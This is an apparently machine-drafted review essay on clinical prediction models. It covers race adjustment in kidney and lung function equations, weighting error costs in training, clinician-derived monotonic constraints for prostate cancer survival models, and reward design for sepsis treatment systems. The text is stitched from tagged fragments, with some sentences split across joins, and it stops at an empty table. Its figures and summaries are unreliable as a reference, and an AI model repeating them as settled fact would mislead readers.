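*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one centre were eligible for a correction. By April 2024, 109 (39.8%) had received one. They were credited with an average of 2.7 years of waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a range from one month to 21 years. Another 104 patients did not receive a correction because the required laboratory results were not available. Of the rest, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died.

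These gains are large for people waiting for a kidney, but the figures measure waiting time, not transplants or survival. The centre's results may also be unusual. Since the number of donated kidneys did not change, moving one candidate forward must move others back. The correction relied on old blood tests, so people who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed may have been the least able to get it.

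### Lung function

Doctors test lungs with a spirometer, which measures how much air a person can blow out. The main results are FEV₁, the volume in the first second, and FVC, the total. Tall people have bigger lungs, so doctors compare each result with the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For a long time, the prediction also used race.

The comparison of lung capacity by race goes back to Samuel Cartwright, a 19th-century plantation physician and defender of slavery who claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. But race adjustment has also protected Black workers. In 1978, US safety rules for cotton dust required a racial correction so that employers would not turn away Black applicants with healthy lungs.

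Older equations multiplied the predicted value by 0.88 for Black patients, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. If the predicted FEV₁ for a White man is 4.0 litres, it would be 3.52 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If both blow 3.0 litres, the White man is at 75% of his predicted value and the Black man at 85%. With the usual lower limit of 80%, only the White man has an abnormal result.

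In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative published separate equations for four racial groups (GLI-2012). Ten years later, it produced a single set, GLI-Global, in which each of the four groups has equal weight. The main American and European respiratory societies now recommend only GLI-Global.

Diao and colleagues (2024), whose work Adibi and Sadatsafavi discuss, projected the effects of switching to race-neutral equations in the United States. About 12.5 million people could have a different classification of lung impairment. Findings of nonobstructive impairment, in which lung volumes are low without signs of narrowed airways, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. Eligibility for jobs such as firefighting could change for 2.28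 million people. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that, among patients who had taken lung tests, the new equations raised the assessed severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of White patients.

A Black patient with early lung disease may therefore get treatment sooner, and a Black veteran may get more compensation, but a healthy Black applicant may fail the medical test for a fire service. The effects are mostly reversed for White people. None of these figures measures whether anyone's health improved.

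Much of the conflict is between two ideas of fairness that usually can't both be met. With race-specific equations, healthy Black and White people have similar scores on average, so an employer's cut-off excludes similar shares of each, as job applicants have good reason to want. With a common equation, Black patients score lower on average, but a given score carries about the same risk of death whatever the patient's race, which doctors have good reason to want. Removing race from the prediction of healthy lung function makes the final score vary more with race, so "race-neutral" describes only the prediction.

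Outcome data have not shown whether GLI-Global or GLI-2012 is the better equation. Diao and colleagues found that both predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that this is weak evidence. They tested a deliberately bad equation that assigns the same expected FEV₁ to everyone, and it predicted death within ten years much better, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. This is probably because the bad equation doesn't adjust the score for age, and older people both blow out less air and die sooner. A reference equation is meant to describe the lungs a patient would have if healthy. Nobody can observe those in someone who is ill, so no true label exists for the people who need the test.

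The developers' label was the lung function of apparently healthy people in each group. If pollution or hazardous work had already reduced the lung function of the Black volunteers, a race-specific equation treats that damage as normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimate how much of the racial gap each approach implicitly puts down to such conditions:

share = (GLI-Global prediction − GLI-2012 prediction for Black people) ÷ (GLI-2012 prediction for White people − GLI-2012 prediction for Black people).

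If the two GLI-2012 predictions are 4.0 and 3.5 litres and GLI-Global gives 3.81, the increase over the lower prediction is 62% of the gap, the share found for Black adults in a US health survey. Race-specific equations assume this share is zero. Earlier work led by Adibi attributed 26.3% of the gap to social conditions. By that estimate, GLI-Global corrects too much and GLI-2012 corrected too little. But the estimate could be too low if the survey missed important exposures, such as childhood air quality.

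### The case against adjustment

Vyas and colleagues argue that many race adjustments direct care away from the patients who need it. The American Heart Association's heart failure score adds three points for any patient who is not Black, which gives Black patients a lower predicted risk of dying in hospital. Doctors use the score when deciding whether to refer patients to cardiology. The Association gave no reason for the adjustment. A score for kidney stones also adds three points, out of a possible 13, for patients who are not Black. When other researchers tested that score on new patients, race did not predict kidney stones.

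"Hidden in Plain Sight" (Vyas et al., 2020) recommends that doctors ask whether a race adjustment rests on robust evidence, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve or worsen health inequities. The kidney stone score fails the evidence test, so rejecting it doesn't require a theory of fairness.

The heart failure score is harder to judge. Its label, death in hospital, is a real outcome, but like the label in the pneumonia project, it covers only admitted patients under existing care. If hospitals admit Black patients at a different stage of illness, the race adjustment could reflect admission patterns as much as patients' risk. That would be a reason to distrust the adjustment even if it makes the score more accurate.

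The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. The study behind it found that marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success, but the developers left those out. Insurance has no direct effect on labour, so its correlation with success suggests that social circumstances or care were part of the explanation. The label also partly reflects clinical decisions, since attempts are often recorded as failures because a doctor decided to operate. A low prediction could discourage doctors from offering the attempt. In 2021 the developers replaced the calculator with a version without race.

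The paper gives mostly indirect evidence of harm and says that the adjustments "may" or "could" steer care away. Its main demonstration of the danger is the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. That algorithm did not use race as an input, so it is not evidence that adding race to an equation harms Black patients.

### The case for adjustment

Manski and colleagues (2023) consider a doctor who wants the best expected outcome for the patient. Let *x* be what the doctor already knows and *z* the patient's race. For each *x*, the best result the doctor can achieve without *z* is the maximum over treatments of the expected benefit averaged across racial groups. With *z*, it is the average of each group's maximum, which can never be lower.

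Suppose a preventive drug is worth taking when a patient's risk of a disease is above 10%, because it gives 10 units of benefit to someone who would otherwise fall ill and causes 1 unit of harm from side effects in everyone who takes it. Two equally large racial groups look the same in every other respect, but their risks are 12% and 4%. A model without race predicts a risk of 8% for everyone, so nobody gets the drug. A model with race identifies the 12% group, whose members gain an average of 0.12 × 10 − 1 = 0.2 units each, while the other group remains untreated and loses nothing.

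The total improvement is the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average gain, here 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 units per patient. Manski (2021) concluded in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* that leaving race out "would harm patients of all races". The proof supports a weaker claim, that no group does worse when doctors use race and that patients gain only if the information changes their treatment. For diabetes screening, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues found in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* that race made risk predictions substantially more accurate but brought only modest gains in clinical utility. The total improvement can be small despite better predictions because most people may be so far from the treatment threshold that race doesn't change the decision, and those near it have little to gain either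 way.

The proof holds regardless of why race predicts the disease, so the fact that race is a social category doesn't refute it. But it assumes that the label is the true outcome, and Manski and colleagues say that it does not cover proxies such as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, with a proxy label, an extra input can make predictions of the true outcome worse. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* gives a clinical example. Its label was whether emergency doctors admitted a patient, so a model given race could learn whom doctors tend to send home. The paper warns that including race might lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission.

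The proof also assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which is reasonable for statins but false for donated kidneys. *Predictably unequal* similarly distinguishes between using race to choose the best treatment for a patient and using it to rank patients for a scarce treatment they all want. Race adjustment is easier to defend when it helps a patient decide whether to take a bone-strengthening drug than when it affects how long a patient waits for a transplant.

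The US version of FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, multiplies Black women's estimated risk by 0.43. Vyas and colleagues fear that this delays treatment. Kanis and others, whom Manski and colleagues cite, reply that accurate risk estimates let doctors see which groups are undertreated. The medical societies that cover fracture risk and thoracic surgery have kept race in their calculators because they found that removing it reduced accuracy disproportionately for underserved groups.

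Another objection is that doctors' use of race encourages people to think race is real and to use it more widely. Jones, one of Vyas's co-authors, argues this in The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*. Manski and Mullahy reply that doctors need race only until they can measure environments and genes directly. The effect Jones describes would occur outside the consultation, so a model of individual decisions can't account for it, and nobody has measured it.

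Patients seem less opposed to race adjustment than doctors are. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 75.3% of 994 adults surveyed in 43 countries were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor, but only 47.1% with a postal code. For lung tests, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged ones. In a separate survey of 66 US lung specialists, 9% recommended race-specific equations and 64% race-averaged ones. But *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

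### Correcting for unequal records

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, consider a case where race helps show how much a doctor can trust another input. A family history of bowel cancer raises a person's risk, but it is recorded only if someone asks about it and the patient knows the answer. "No known family history" is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a patient whose relatives rarely saw doctors.

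In a study of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black, Black participants had slightly more bowel cancer over ten years than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%) but reported a family history of it less often (5.9% against 8.4%). A reported history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no difference among Black participants. A model that leaves out race must give family history the same weight for everyone.

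The researchers compared a model without race to one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The model without race underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration for both groups, and Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. The AUROC among Black participants rose only slightly, from 0.608 to 0.611.

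This is a good counterexample to the idea that race adjustment always takes care away from Black patients. However, missing family histories probably explain only a small part of the change. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer. If 10% of them had an unrecorded family history, and a history doubles the risk, their average risk would be only about 10% higher. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to factors including screening, access to care and environment. Race in this model therefore predicts both the disease and the error in the records.

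The label, a cancer found through surveys, cancer registries or death records, is close to the true outcome. It could still miss cancers in people who were never tested, and the adjustment would then be too small. Zink and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the outcome, but they warn that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased.

When race is used as a proxy for a known measurement error, it is better to measure the cause of the error. Pulse oximeters clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen with light. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can read too high in people with darker skin. A model that uses those readings without correcting them could miss dangerously low oxygen. Adjusting for race would correct the error only roughly, because skin tone varies within every racial group.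 Manski and colleagues note that skin tone can be measured objectively.

### Why deleting race may not remove it

Deleting race from a model's inputs often fails to remove its influence, as with the cost algorithm. Race is even harder to remove from images. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) summarises work by Gichoya and colleagues (2022), whose networks identified patients' recorded race from medical images of every body part tested. Body mass index, breast density and the distribution of disease did not explain the result. Other researchers have predicted race from clinical notes.

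A network that can identify a patient's race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Brown and colleagues found with their shortcut test that a model for detecting enlarged hearts did use race, but each new model needs its own test.

Such tests require hospitals to keep recording race even if no model uses it as an input. Vyas and colleagues also want race kept in descriptive statistics, because without it nobody could see the disparities.

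## Putting clinical priorities into training: error costs, constraints and clinician feedback

Missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary scan or course of antibiotics. Yet developers often fit and test models as if the two errors were equally bad. They can account for this difference through the loss function, when they choose among trained models, or when someone decides how to act on a prediction. The loss function isn't always the best place to do it, even though it is what training optimises.

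### From error costs to a threshold

Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving them untreated, and *H* the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. If a patient's probability of disease is *p*, treatment gains *pB* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*H*. The two are equal at the threshold

*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*),

and treatment is worthwhile for anyone at higher risk. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At nine to one, it is 10%.

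Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tailored Bayes* that choosing a risk threshold saves people from having to put a number on every outcome, because the threshold already implies how bad one error is relative to the other. In an example from *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats at a risk of 5% is judging an untreated case to be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. By the same arithmetic, doctors who continue life support only when a coma patient's chance of recovery is above 1% are treating the loss of someone who would have recovered as 99 times as bad as continuing intensive care for someone who wouldn't, though they may never have thought of it that way.

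Net benefit applies the same ratio to a whole group. If doctors following a model treat TP patients who have the disease and FP patients who don't, out of *n* in total, then

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the treatment threshold is 10%. A model flags 80 of the 100, plus 200 healthy patients. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.058, the same as finding 58 of the sick patients with no false positives. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody does too in this case, because each true positive offsets nine false positives, and there would be 100 true positives and 900 false ones.

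The comparison changes if missed cases are worse. At a threshold of 1%, treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.091. A model that still flagged the same 280 people would score 0.078, so the hospital would do better to treat everybody. Since people can reasonably disagree about the ratio, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* recommends plotting a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds.

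AUROC can't replace this calculation. If a model's predictions are all half the true risk, it still ranks patients correctly, but doctors who treat at a predicted risk of 10% or more would not treat patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%.

True positives are hard to count from medical records. *The continuous net benefit*, which uses statins as its example, defines them as people who receive the drug and would have had a heart attack or similar event without it. When a statin prevents the event, the patient looks like a false positive in the records, so a model tested on patients who were already being treated can seem less useful than it is.

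Many developers don't report net benefit. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, decision curves are still the exception in that field. When researchers drew them for a comparison using a large national database, machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### Training on the weighted objective

A developer who accepts a ratio of 99 to 1 could build it into the loss function, so that errors on X-rays showing pneumonia count 99 times as much as errors on other X-rays. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They trained a neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays from a public collection, each labelled with one disease or none, once with the weighted loss and once with the ordinary loss. They then adjusted the second version's predictions to reflect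 the same weights.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the adjustment is

adjusted prediction = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*),

where *q* is the probability of disease and *w* is the weight on it. A network trained on the weighted loss should produce this same number, if it has learned *q* correctly. With a weight of 99, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 9.9/(9.9 + 0.9), or about 92%.

That 92% would badly mislead a doctor who read it as a probability, but it leads to the right decision. A true risk of 1% becomes a prediction of 50%, so a system that reports pneumonia whenever its prediction exceeds 50% is using the 1% risk threshold that the costs imply.

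If the two networks had learned equally well, they would therefore have performed equally well. The table shows averages over five training runs, with each disease in turn carrying the weight of 99. A lower weighted loss is better, as is a higher utility score, which counts correct diagnoses using the same weights.

| Disease with the weight of 99 | Share of training images | Loss: weighted training | Loss: plain training, then adjustment | Utility: weighted training | Utility: plain training, then adjustment |
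|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

The network trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss than the plain network with predictions adjusted for the costs. For pneumonia, the worst of the five plain runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. Without the adjustment, the plain network did worse than the weighted one because its predictions did not account for the costs.

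### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating how a network learns which X-rays look like pneumonia from how it chooses a prediction given what it has learned. Weights correct the choice of prediction but can weaken the incentive to learn. At a weight of 99, the best prediction is 92% for a patient with a true risk of 10% and 99.9% for one with a true risk of 90%. Telling these two patients apart hardly changes the prediction, so training hardly rewards it.

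A calculation with invented groups shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network can't distinguish between the patients in a group, then learns to split them into two halves with different risks. The table shows how far its average loss falls, with the weights scaled to average 1.

| What the network learns | Fall in plain loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| A group at 50% risk splits into 10% and 90% | 0.37 | 0.017 |
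| A group at 1% risk splits into 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.0050 | 0.0057 |

Under the weighted loss, the large, fairly easy distinction in the top row is worth about a twentieth as much as under the plain loss. The fine distinction in the bottom row is worth slightly more.

In one sense the weighted loss is right, because a doctor working at a 1% threshold would treat patients with a 10% and a 90% probability of pneumonia alike, whereas the difference between 0.1% and 1.9% changes the decision. Weighted training presumably runs into trouble because a network learns what pneumonia looks like from the obvious cases, and needs that knowledge before it can recognise the faint ones. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training could work better where the initial learning is very easy.

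### How far the result generalises

The paper's other application was sorting everyday photographs. Plain training followed by adjustment cut the weighted loss by 27% when the weight was on cats and by 15% when it was on maple trees. Both applications classified images into several categories. Related work by three of the same researchers treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found a statistically significant but economically small difference. Most clinical risk models also predict a yes-or-no outcome, so the choice may not matter much for them.

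Another, simpler explanation may be that roughly 200 pneumonia images carried almost a quarter of the total weight in training, and a network that depends so heavily on a few images will tend to learn their peculiarities. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation and reject it because, if it were right, the plain network should win even without adjustment. Their argument isn't very convincing, because the unadjusted predictions ignore the costs and would score badly on a weighted objective whichever explanation is right.

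The theory shows that weighting can reduce what a network learns, but not that it always does. The working paper also has not been peer reviewed. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that training on the true objective must give the best result on it.

It doesn't conflict with the 1990s pneumonia project, where penalising missed deaths thirty times as heavily as false alarms sharply reduced the number of deaths in the low-risk group. That program sorted patients into risk groups without estimating a probability for each patient, so there were no probabilities to adjust afterwards.

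### Clinical measures in development

Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, make a seemingly opposite proposal, that training a model to maximise net benefit will in some cases make it more useful than training it on an unweighted loss such as mean squared error. They present this as a hypothesis, cite some preliminary evidence and ask for research into when it holds.

One obstacle to training on net benefit is that neural networks learn through small changes that reduce the loss, and most small changes leave net benefit unchanged. For example, raising a patient's predicted risk from 6% to 7% makes no difference at a threshold of 10%. Developers would need a smoother approximation of net benefit, which would itself be a kind of proxy.

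Karapanagiotis and colleagues offer one way round this for logistic regression. They fit an ordinary model first, use it to estimate each patient's risk, and then fit a second model in which patient *i* has the weight

*w*ᵢ = exp[−λ(estimated riskᵢ − *t*)²].

Patients close to the threshold get the most weight. With a threshold of 10% and λ set to 10, a patient at 10% has a weight of 1, a patient at 50% has a weight of 0.20, and a patient at 90% has a weight near zero. Developers choose λ by testing different values on held-out data, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary model. Karapanagiotis and colleagues report that this weighting improved predictions over standard methods in one heart surgery application and two breast cancer applications.

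Clinical measures can also guide development without entering the loss function. In *Beyond validation loss*, Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026) trained models in the ordinary way and used clinical measures only to choose among them. Their first experiment concerned a device that diagnoses infection with *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, by detecting movement in fresh blood. If the blood has clotted, the worms can't move and the test can give a false negative, so they needed a model to detect clotting. The model scored seven video frames per patient, and a rule combined the scores into one result.

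The researchers searched for the best settings twice, once by AUROC across frames and once by AUROC across patients. The two measures were uncorrelated. Settings that classified frames well were no better than others at classifying patients, which is what matters clinically.

In the second experiment, a neural network learned to distinguish twins from single pregnancies in ultrasound videos. Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest, which here was after 22 of 40 passes through the data. AUROC levelled off at about pass 20. But the project required a specificity of at least 90%, so the model could wrongly flag at most one in ten single pregnancies as twins. Sensitivity at that specificity kept rising until pass 29, and a version of AUROC restricted to specificities above 90% rose until pass 39.

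These results are suggestive, but Delahunt and colleagues judged the models on the same held-out data they had used to choose them. A model chosen for its score on a measure will usually look good on it, so the comparison needs new patients. Another drawback is that the later models, which were trained longer, gave very low scores to twins scanned before about 80 days, although this improved the overall separation. That may be acceptable if the women carrying them come back for another scan, but much less so if they have only one.

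### Calibration when a disease becomes rarer

A threshold is only useful if the predicted probabilities are right for the doctor's patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) deals with the common case in which a disease's prevalence differs between the hospital that uses a model and the setting where developers built it.

Suppose 10% of patients had the disease in the training data, but only 1% have it at a clinic that wants to use the model. If the disease looks the same in both places, the clinic can correct each prediction by dividing its odds by 11, the ratio of the training odds (1 to 9) to the clinic's odds (1 to 99). A prediction of 30% becomes 3.75%. If the clinic treats patients whose risk is above 10%, it would treat this patient without the correction but not with it. The correction fails if the clinic's patients also have milder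 disease, because the same inputs are then stronger or weaker evidence of disease than they were in the training data.

Developers often don't know the prevalence in advance. Flores and colleagues therefore ask experts for a lower and an upper limit, and average the model's net benefit over the prevalences between them. They spread the weight evenly on a log-odds scale, so if the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, prevalences below 1 in 1,000 get about half the weight. The resulting score penalises miscalibration only in the range where it could change a decision.

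Flores and colleagues illustrate the problem with predictions of death in intensive care. AUROC was noticeably better for Black patients than for White patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for Black patients and almost perfectly calibrated for White patients. A hospital that compared only AUROC would have concluded that the model served Black patients better. They acknowledge that the public dataset contained too few Black patients who died to establish whether this holds more widely.

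### Which claims conflict

Most of this is compatible with Autor and colleagues' findings. Delahunt and colleagues train with the ordinary loss, and argue against training directly on patient-level results because datasets usually contain too few patients. Flores and colleagues focus on evaluating models. They all agree that error costs should affect decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether error costs should also shape what a model learns. Vickers and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, and Karapanagiotis and colleagues report that it did, while Autor and colleagues found that it did harm. All three could be right, because the effect may depend on the model. Logistic regression has too few adjustable parts to fit every patient well, so it makes sense to concentrate its accuracy near the threshold. A large neural network is flexible enough to fit patients at every level of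 risk, but it has to learn the features of disease from the data and needs as many examples as possible. The weights also differ, since Autor and colleagues weight patients by diagnosis and Karapanagiotis and colleagues by distance from the threshold. To settle the question, researchers would have to train both kinds of model with both kinds of weights on the same patients, then compare net benefit on new patients.

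Until then, plain training followed by adjustment seems the better default for neural networks, though neither approach can make up for a wrong label. It also lets patients apply different thresholds to the same probability, depending on whether they fear the side effects or the disease more, whereas a model trained with errors weighted 99 to 1 builds in the same trade-off for everyone. Decision analysts keep probabilities separate from utilities for the same reason.

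### Underspecification

Even after developers choose the label, inputs and loss function, the data rarely determine a single model. Suppose older men in a dataset also tend to have more advanced tumours. One model might predict death mainly from age and another mainly from tumour stage. Both could predict equally well on average but give different predictions for a young man with an advanced tumour. Researchers call it underspecification when the same training process can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in their predictions for individual patients.

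Developers can't use standard tests to choose between such models, but they may be able to use doctors' knowledge. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tries this with models that predict whether a man will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer.

The researchers used the records of 85,432 men from a national US cancer database who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiotherapy. About 75% survived ten years. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers had to leave out men who were still alive when last seen but had less than ten years of follow-up, while keeping men who died within that time. The models had 23 inputs and used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

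The researchers tested what a model had learned about tumour stage by setting every test patient's stage to the same value, averaging the predicted survival, and repeating this for each stage. Predicted survival should fall as stage rises, but in the model trained on all 68,345 available patients, it went up and down. The same happened with PSA (a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer) and with one of the grades pathologists give the tumour. It happened even at values common in the data, so a shortage of patients can't fully explain it.

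### Building in what clinicians expect

Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. When most agreed that an increase would always raise or always lower survival, the researchers discussed that input further with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine inputs for which an increase should only lower survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, PSA and two tumour grades.

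They then trained models with these expectations as monotonic constraints. For a constrained input *x*ⱼ and any increase *d*, the predicted survival *f* must satisfy

*f*(…, *x*ⱼ + *d*, …) ≤ *f*(…, *x*ⱼ, …),

with all the other inputs held fixed. In a decision tree, this means that when the algorithm splits patients by tumour stage, it can accept the split only if the patients with the higher stage get the same or a lower prediction. Later splits have to stay within the limits that the earlier ones set.

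With the full training set, the constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients but made no visible difference with more. The two models' predictions differed most when the training sets were small, and the disagreement levelled off above zero as the sets grew.

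To test whether any constraint would have been harmless, Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine, which forced predicted survival to rise with age, stage and the other constrained variables. Performance fell significantly at every size. Badly wrong beliefs can therefore show up in performance, but this was an easy test. It provides little evidence about beliefs that are right for most patients and wrong for a few, which are the more likely kind of mistake.

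The researchers evaluated performance only with AUROC and a related ranking measure, so the constraints could have improved or worsened calibration or net benefit without them noticing.

### Asking clinicians which model is better

Surveys take time, and doctors can't always express what they know as rules. Developers of language models often show people two answers and train the model on which one they prefer. Vallon and colleagues asked whether this could work for risk models, where the output is a single number and a doctor has no obvious way to tell whether 71% is a better estimate than 76%.

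They therefore showed clinicians how each model had reached its prediction. For each patient, one bar chart showed the five inputs that most affected the constrained model's prediction, and a second did the same for the unconstrained model. The charts used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by how much each one raised or lowered it. Six clinicians watched a ten-minute video, took a short test to check that they understood the charts, and then judged 36 patients each. The researchers randomised which patients each clinician saw and which model appeared on the left. They trained the models on only 400 patients and favoured pairs whose explanations differed a lot, to make any difference easier to detect.

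The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

Vallon and colleagues instead emphasise that the more the two explanations differed for a patient, the more likely the clinician was to choose the constrained model. Each extra unit of difference raised the odds of that choice by about 34% (P = 0.031), and the average difference was about 5 units. They take this as first evidence that clinicians can give the kind of feedback such training needs.

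That reading is too generous. If clinicians chose the constrained model more often as the difference grew, but less than half the time overall, they must have tended to choose the unconstrained one when the difference was small. Training on all of their choices would not have pushed the model towards the constraints overall. Only one clinician reviewed each patient, so nobody knows whether two would have agreed.

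The charts may be part of the reason. A bar chart for one man shows how much his tumour stage lowered his predicted survival. It doesn't show that the model would have predicted better survival for him at a *higher* stage, which is the fault that the constraints remove. Clinicians would probably have found the curves that first revealed the problem easier to judge, and they would need to review each input only once.

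### When clinicians are wrong

Doctors can also edit a readable model by hand, as in the pneumonia project, where an expert could redraw the graph for asthma. Constraints are less flexible but work on models that nobody can read. They can also leave part of an error in place. If developers had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk of death, the best fit to those data would have been a model in which asthma made no difference. The model would have rated an asthmatic patient as safe to send home as anyone else with the same symptoms.

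The main objection to both methods is that clinicians' beliefs can be wrong, and a model that includes a wrong belief will repeat the mistake and make it seem supported by data. The constraints in the prostate study came from five clinicians and one collaborator. Constraints based on a survey of the emergency doctors whom Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied might have made a model overlook the same high-risk patients the doctors did. The race adjustment for kidney function also rested partly on a belief about muscle mass that later analyses called into question.

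Some correct clinical beliefs should not be imposed on a model. Doctors who say that a higher stage means worse survival may be thinking of the disease itself, whereas the records show survival after treatment. If men with more advanced tumours received more aggressive treatment and survived longer as a result, a curve showing survival rising with stage would describe the data accurately. Forcing the curve downwards would hide the effect of treatment without removing it from the rest of the model.

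Odd curves are also useful as warnings. If the pneumonia researchers had constrained the effects of asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain from the start, nobody would have seen anything strange. It seems wise to train an unconstrained model first and find out why its predictions differ from doctors' expectations before adding constraints.

Developers can also examine the patients whom one model places above the treatment threshold and the other places below it, because the choice of model matters for these patients. If the constrained model better predicts their later outcomes, that supports the clinicians' belief. The two prostate models had the same AUROC across all 17,087 test patients, but they could still have performed quite differently in this smaller group.

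## Reward functions for treatment recommendations

A risk model leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. Reinforcement learning systems are designed to recommend treatment in illnesses where doctors have to decide again every few hours and each decision affects the next. The system learns to maximise a reward, a score that developers assign to what happens to the patient. The weights in a reward work like the penalties for different errors in a loss function, except that they apply to a whole course of treatment.

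Sepsis is a common test case. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels. The doses and timing vary widely.

### Learning a treatment policy from old records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the best-known system from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions. Every four hours, they assigned each patient to one of 750 states based on 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five doses of fluid with one of five doses of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if the patient had died, and zero at every step before that.

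A policy assigns an action to each state. Its value is the average total reward of patients treated according to it,

V = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The algorithm used the records to estimate how often patients in one state moved to another after each action, then searched for the policy with the highest value.

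With this reward, a policy under which 70% of patients survive has a value of about 70 − 30 = 40. On a second set of 79,073 admissions, the researchers estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. If these values were accurate, the AI Clinician's policy would lead to at least 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where about 16 per 100 died in hospital. Better dosing of two familiar treatments is very unlikely to prevent nearly every death, so the estimate is suspect.

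### Survival, organ scores and mixtures

Survival is an attractive reward because patients care about it directly. But the algorithm gets only one signal after as many as 18 decisions, so it is hard to learn which of them mattered. The cut-off date also matters, as it did for the pneumonia label. *medR* (2026) counts only deaths before discharge from intensive care in its survival reward.

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that the AI Clinician also needed short-term rewards, such as for keeping blood pressure in a healthy range. They said that without these rewards it could not learn how the drugs relate to blood pressure. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed to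 trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against treating the numbers.

Many developers reward improvements in the SOFA score, which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 24. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favors this reward over one based on a final outcome because it can be used to judge each step of treatment.

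An invented example shows the danger. A large volume of fluid can quickly raise blood pressure and urine output, but the excess may damage organs later. Suppose a patient with a SOFA score of 10 can receive a large or a moderate volume over two steps:

| | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 | Chance of survival |
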